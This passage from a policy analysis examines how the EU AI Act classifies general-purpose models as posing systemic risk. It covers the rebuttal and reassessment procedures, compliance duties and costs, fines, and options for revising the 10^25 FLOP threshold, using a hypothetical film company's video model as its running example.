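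If the Commission accepts the arguments on 1 October, the duties end on the day the company learns of the decision. By then, the company will have been subject to them for almost four months, including the end of training and possibly the release. It would avoid the duties entirely only if the decision arrived before 10 June. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from June, so a company that had waited for the decision before complying would have been in breach the whole time. According to Mondaq, the maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover.

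This limits how well the procedure corrects over-inclusion. It can spare the provider of a harmless model years of monitoring, but it may not spare them the initial evaluation and security work, which must be done while the Commission is still reviewing the submission.

### When an accepted model changes

A provider whose arguments the Commission has accepted must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that they will. The provider must also do so if it discovers that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse the acceptance.

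This rule is especially important when a provider has relied on forecasts. Suppose the film company predicted that its model would solve 20% of a set of visual puzzles, and the finished model solves 80%. The company would have to report this, because its original case depended on the lower figure. It should also notify the Commission before connecting the generator to a language model in a single trained network, since the combined model could do much more than make videos.

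Relying on forecasts also gives providers a reason to test their finished models less, because thorough testing may reveal abilities that would lose them the exemption. The Commission could address this by accepting a provider's case on the condition that it runs specified tests at the end of training and submits the results. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines expressly require such a condition.

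A provider whose arguments fail can presumably challenge the decision in the EU courts, as with other Commission decisions, but Article 52 gives it no right to request a reassessment later. Suppose the film company's generator is among the best in the world when the company notifies the Commission, and ten better ones appear over the next two years. The company has no set procedure for showing that its model is no longer among the most advanced. Newer models have already surpassed many of those above 10^25 FLOP, so the missing procedure could become the largest gap in the EU's process for removing systemic-risk status.

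### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel consists of 60 independent experts and has begun meeting. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, or one already exempted from the compute presumption.

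Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute and the types of input and output. Recital 111 also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. If the film company wins its exemption and then sells the generator to 12,000 advertising agencies, the Commission could reconsider the exemption on that ground, even if the model hasn't changed.

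A provider's duties for a designated model start when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can request a reassessment, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission designated the film company's model on 1 September 2027, the company could first ask in March 2028. It could point to a collapse in its number of customers, but not to a test result it had left out the first time. The Commission doesn't have to carry out the reassessment. If it does and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

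The right to request reassessment doesn't extend to a provider whose model the Commission designated because the provider had failed to notify it.

| How the model entered the class | How the provider can contest its status |
|---|---|
| Compute presumption | arguments attached to the notification |
| Designation under the Annex XIII criteria | reassessment after six months, for new reasons |
| Designation after a failure to notify | no reassessment under Article 52 |

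The procedure in the middle row is the most generous to providers over the long term. A provider whose model was covered by the compute presumption gets one early chance to contest its status, while a provider whose model the Commission designated individually can keep submitting new evidence. It would be easy to give both providers this continuing right, and the case for it is stronger under the compute presumption, which is a cruder way of choosing models.

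### No public record of use

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires, or any decision on a provider's arguments. The Act does not set a date for the first list. The Act's protection of trade secrets could more easily justify omitting technical details than omitting the names of well-known models.

Providers may have contested classifications even though no decisions have been published. The Commission has to explain its decision to the provider, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish the explanation. A case could be pending, or the Commission could have settled one privately. Once a list of systemic-risk models exists, outsiders will be able to see which well-known models above 10^25 FLOP are missing, but not whether a missing model is exempt or its provider never notified the Commission.

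Most providers would also have had little reason to contest systemic-risk status so far. For most of the models on Epoch AI's list, providers have until August 2027 to comply. Exempting one video model would save OpenAI or Google some work, but they would still need most of the same staff and procedures for their chatbots. A specialist video company would gain more, but may not have crossed the threshold yet.

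It is also unclear how many cases the Commission could handle. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 40 more models will pass 10^25 FLOP during 2027. If providers contested half of these classifications, officials would have about 20 technical files to assess in a year, while also investigating incidents and evaluating the most dangerous models. The Act's use of the word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected far fewer cases.

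Officials may find a provider's evidence harder to check than to read. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. A rebuttal depends on the same kinds of claims, and the provider making them has more to gain from a favourable answer. Until officials can repeat a provider's tests, they have good reason to accept only the clearest cases, even though this means rejecting some from providers whose models are harmless.

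### Regimes without an individual exit

California has no comparable procedure. If the film company trained a model with ten times as much compute (2.3 × 10^26 FLOP), it could avoid the state's rules only by deciding for itself that a video generator isn't designed for general output and therefore isn't a foundation model.

The difference arises partly because the laws set different thresholds. California's is ten times higher than the EU's, so it catches fewer models and has less need for an exemption process. The film company's actual model, trained with 2.3 × 10^25 operations, falls below California's threshold, so the company doesn't have to prove anything. The EU's lower threshold catches more models and relies on the Commission to exempt the harmless ones, which works only if the Commission does so reasonably often and quickly.

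South Korea reportedly combines a compute threshold with other criteria that a model must meet. If so, a large model that fails any of those criteria is never classified, and its provider has nothing to contest. The effect on over-inclusion would depend on who has to show that the criteria apply. If the government does, a harmless model is unclassified by default, but officials need evidence about every large model they want to cover. If companies assess themselves, the Korean rule would have the same weakness as the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, since the company with the most to gain makes the first judgement.

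## What wrongful inclusion costs and whether to move the threshold

If a harmless model stays in the EU's systemic-risk class, its provider must keep testing it, managing its risks, reporting incidents and maintaining security. This costs roughly $2 million a year, which is a minor expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a specialist developer. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove from the class nearly every model on Epoch AI's list that has a numerical compute estimate, but it would also remove GPT-5, one of the most capable models with such an estimate.

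### The four duties

*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the extra duties. The table shows how they apply to the film company from the previous section, which trained a text-to-video model with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. We assume the company failed to get an exemption.

| Duty | What the Act requires | What the film company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | state-of-the-art protocols and tools, with documented adversarial testing | pay testers to try to get attack plans or political fakes out of the generator |
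| Risk mitigation | assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from development, release or use | study manipulation in depth and explain why the other risks are remote |
| Incident reporting | track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, with possible corrective measures | find out how people misuse its clips after they leave the studio |
| Cybersecurity | adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | guard the parameters and the chips it rents |

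A provider can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. A provider that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. More than twenty companies have signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). Meta declined to sign.

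Signatories to the Code must also assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. A large AI developer may already have such people, but a film-software company would probably have to hire some.

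Under the Code, a provider has less to do if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that has already been assessed. This mostly helps large companies, because a provider can most easily compare a new model with an earlier one of its own. OpenAI could compare a new video generator with Sora, but the film company has no earlier model above the threshold. The Code also lets smaller firms comply in simpler ways, which would help the film company if it is small enough. Neither concession removes the four duties, because a voluntary code can't override the Act.

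### What open developers lose

Developers that release their models openly have more to lose from wrongful inclusion, because three exemptions end if the model is in the systemic-risk class. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, these developers normally don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must use a free and open-source licence and publish the parameters, architecture and usage information. They also don't need a representative in the EU, according to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*.

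A successor to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with twice the compute would exceed the threshold. Its developer could lose the exemptions and take on the four duties. Incident reporting would be especially awkward, because developers usually can't see what people do with copies they run on their own computers.

### The size of the fines

The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Grounds include breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading answers to a request for information, and refusing access for an evaluation. None of these requires proof that the model harmed anyone, so a provider that ignored its duties because its model was harmless could still be fined.

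The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is hard on small companies. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million maximum applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it. An actual fine could be far lower. As Uuk notes, the Commission can also demand measures to reduce risk or remove a model from the market, and removal could hurt a company with one product more than a fine would.

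### A rough price for compliance

The Act contains no estimate of what the Article 55 duties cost. The European Commission expected the amendments it proposed in 2025 to reduce compliance costs for businesses, but most of them concerned other parts of the Act, such as the rules for high-risk AI systems.

Public figures for some of the work still allow a rough estimate. The film company's training run costs about $16 million at the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed. Testing whether fine-tuning can add dangerous abilities might cost 1% of that, or $160,000. The biological dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues borrowed for their filtering experiments cost more than $200,000 to make. If the company also employs eight specialists at $200,000 each, the first year of this work costs about $2 million.

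That is an eighth of the cost of the training run. For a model the size of Grok 4, which would cost about $350 million to train at the same prices, $2 million would be only 0.6%. The staffing figure is an assumption. The estimate leaves out better security, which could be the most expensive item, and lost sales if the company delays its European release.

Harmless models also take up the regulator's time. If officials spent four person-months on each of 20 harmless models, the work would take almost seven person-years. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, so this would use nearly a fifth of its capacity for a year and leave less time for dangerous models.

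### When inclusion is worth the cost

The earlier cost formula needs the chance that a particular model will cause a catastrophe, which a regulator rarely knows. It may be easier to judge whether the model is dangerous. Let q be the probability that it is and H the expected harm from a dangerous model without the extra duties. As before, r is the share of harm the duties avert and c their cost. Inclusion is worthwhile when:

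q > c ÷ (r × H)

Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $10 billion, so the expected harm H is $100 million. If inclusion costs $2 million and the duties avert all the harm, the regulator should include any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. The cutoff rises to 4% if the duties avert half the harm and to 20% if they avert a tenth. If they avert 2% or less, even a model that is certain to be dangerous isn't worth the cost of including.

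The share of harm averted can vary as much as the danger itself. The probabilities below are invented, but they show how different kinds of model can give different answers:

| Model | Chance it is dangerous | Share of harm averted | Value of harm averted | Cost | Include? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chatbot | 50% | 50% | $25 million | $2 million | yes |
| Overtaken chatbot | 10% | 2% | $200,000 | $2 million | no |
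| Video generator from a specialist | 0.5% | 50% | $250,000 | $2 million | no |
| Video generator from a company with a safety team | 0.5% | 50% | $250,000 | $200,000 | yes |

The overtaken chatbot is fairly likely to be dangerous, but regulating it prevents little harm if criminals can download something equally good. The two video generators are identical, and including the second is worthwhile only because its developer already has most of the necessary staff.

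If the possible disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage instead of $10 billion, the cutoff that assumes half the harm is averted would fall from 4% to 0.04%. People who worry about disasters on that scale can therefore reasonably accept a great deal of over-inclusion, though they would still need some reason to think that a video generator could contribute to such a disaster.

An early test that clears harmless models also lowers the cutoff. Suppose the test costs $200,000, clears 80% of harmless models and never clears a dangerous one. For a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous, the test and any duties that follow would cost $632,000 on average, because most such models would avoid the full $2 million. If the duties avert half the harm, the benefit is $1 million, so testing the model first is worthwhile, although automatically imposing all the duties isn't. The cutoff falls from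 4% to about 1.2%. Real tests will miss some dangerous models, which reduces the benefit. The EU's procedure also saves less than this example suggests, because the duties apply while the Commission considers a provider's arguments.

### The dispute over 10^25

In July 2025, just before the duties began to apply, France and Germany were pressing the Commission to raise the threshold and ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission planned to brief EU governments on an update to the threshold at a meeting on 18 September. The only EU developer on Epoch AI's list is the French company Mistral, with two models estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold slightly above 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have excluded both.

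Governments protecting their companies supported a change, and so did some experts. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned about catastrophic risks, was among those who backed revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers contest their classification, so these experts presumably wanted a clearer or stronger procedure.

The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole Act. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency among the developments that could justify a change. More efficient hardware makes larger training runs common, which is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

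If algorithms become 2.7 times more efficient each year (the middle of the slower published estimates), a model trained with 10^25 FLOP three years from now will be about as capable as one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP today. A new model just above the threshold may therefore be much more capable than the models legislators had in mind in 2023, even though it is well behind today's best. Raising the threshold makes sense if the EU wants to regulate only the most advanced models, but it is harder to defend if the purpose is to cover every model that can do a fixed amount of damage.

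The Commission listed the threshold review among its priorities in an internal note of February 2026, but LexisNexis reports that the first priority was procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines. The systemic-risk criteria had a lower priority, and it was unclear whether the Commission would still adopt them that year. Putting the compute threshold ahead of the criteria is unfortunate for providers of narrow models, because better criteria could help show that a model is weak despite its training compute.

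By April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. He called the issue an early test of whether the law could adapt to the market while staying predictable for companies.

Uuk's account of the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where EU governments discuss how to apply the Act, covers industrial AI, national testing schemes and the board's own rules, but no threshold change. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, on its panel's 23 November meeting, describes discussions of evaluations and of risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but doesn't mention the threshold. As of early December 2026, the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP, and no date for a change had been announced.

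### What a 10^26 threshold would remove

The EU could adopt the American figure of 10^26. Epoch AI gives numerical compute estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its list, so the effect on those 25 is easy to calculate:

| Threshold | Models left | One of the models removed at this step | One of the models left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | | Mistral Large |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | Mistral Large | GPT-4 |
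| 4 × 10^25 | 6 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| 10^26 | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Grok-3 |

This calculation treats Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5, which Epoch puts at exactly 1.0 × 10^25, as being at or just above the existing threshold.

Only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would remain on the list if the threshold were 10^26. Claude Opus 4 is uncertain because Epoch's speculative estimate is 1.5 × 10^26, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch's newer estimate for GPT-4.5 is 3.8 × 10^26, so a corrected list would probably have three models above that threshold. The other eight entries, including the three video generators and strong reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimates.

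Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove nearly all the overtaken models that have compute estimates, including Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and the oil company Aramco's Metabrain. It would also remove models that cross 10^25 only because the EU counts compute used to generate private synthetic data. Sora and Veo would probably fall below the new threshold too, since Epoch's reference model, Movie Gen, used less than a tenth of 10^26 FLOP. The new threshold would still cover GPT-4.5, which used a large amount of compute but was less capable than OpenAI's later GPT-5.

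A 10^26 threshold would miss some capable models, most clearly GPT-5. It would also miss Claude Sonnet 4, whose compute is speculatively estimated at 5 × 10^25. The intermediate threshold of 4 × 10^25 has the same weakness, since it would still cover Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023 but exclude the much more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025.

In the EU, falling below the compute threshold wouldn't automatically exempt GPT-5, because officials could still classify it on its capabilities or designate it individually. But if the provider disagreed, officials would have to show that the model was advanced enough, whereas above the threshold the provider has to produce the evidence. Raising the threshold would therefore shift the burden of proof to officials for models that fell below it, which matters most when a provider doesn't want to be covered and officials have little information.

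California has no similar fallback, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model there. The same threshold would do less harm in the EU if officials used their other powers.

### A threshold that follows the frontier

A threshold tied to the largest known training run would solve part of the ageing problem. For example, a threshold of one tenth of Grok 4's estimated compute would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the estimates are right, this would exclude the film company's model and most models that newer ones have overtaken, but still include GPT-5.

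A developer would need to know the threshold before starting a training run. The Commission could publish it each January and leave it unchanged for the year, which would avoid the uncertainty of Hooker's percentile rule. Secret training runs would still make the frontier hard to locate.

The larger problem is that one company could change other developers' duties. If a developer announced a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the next threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and models below it would leave the class without becoming safer. The Commission could prevent this by capping the threshold at the lowest compute level at which tests had found seriously dangerous abilities. But if developers kept reaching those abilities with less compute, the cap would fall too, and the rule would bring back the over-inclusion it was meant to reduce.

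### Adding a test of modality or capability

A modality test sorts models by the kind of output they produce, as the EU's criterion for general-purpose models already does. The Commission could apply the presumption at the systemic-risk threshold only to models that generate language, including code.

Developers know what type of output a model will produce before they train it, so this test would be as convenient as counting compute. It would remove the three video generators from Epoch's list and leave the other 30 models. That would eliminate over-inclusion if the video generators were the only harmless models, but it would fix only three of 13 errors if ten of the general models were also harmless. Officials would also have to individually designate any video generator they thought posed a serious risk of manipulation.

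A capability test could remove overtaken and inefficient models as well. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would run a fixed set of tests on hacking, biology and long autonomous tasks, and those whose models scored low would have only light duties. Officials would need to repeat some tests to check the provider's results. The results would arrive after training, so the provider would still have to protect the model until then. Of the remedies, this is the closest to the early test in the cost calculation, and it would reduce over-inclusion the most if the tests were reliable.

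### Starting with the company

A company-level trigger could copy the American states' revenue test of $500 million a year, which would exempt a small film-software company. It would still cover the video generators from OpenAI and Google, but those companies can add a model to an existing safety programme fairly cheaply.

Revenue can be badly misleading, though. Aramco earns far more than $500 million from oil, so the trigger would still cover its modest language model and could exempt a much more capable one from a start-up. Spending on AI research would be a better measure, but regulators would have to audit how companies divided their costs.

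The next table compares the remedies on four models. "In" means the compute presumption or added trigger covers the model, ignoring individual designation. The revenue and capability tests apply on top of the 10^25 threshold.

| Rule | Film company's model, 2.3 × 10^25 | Metabrain, 1.1 × 10^25 | GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, as now | in | in | in | out |
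| 10^26 | out | out | out | out |
| One tenth of the largest known run | out | out | in | out |
| 10^25 and language output | out | in | in | out |
| 10^25 and a capability test | probably out | probably out | in | out |
| 10^25 and $500 million in revenue | out if the company is small | in | in | out |

Every rule in the table misses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores about as high as GPT-5. Adding conditions to the existing threshold can't fix this, because conditions can only reduce the number of models covered. The Commission could catch efficient models without burdening many harmless ones by lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP and using the capability test to decide who gets the full duties. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would then have to take the test, but so would weaker models such as Llama 3.1 70B. If the test is reliable and costs $200,000, screening is justified by the earlier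 calculation even for models with a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If it is unreliable, the lower threshold would mainly give the Commission more harmless models to deal with.
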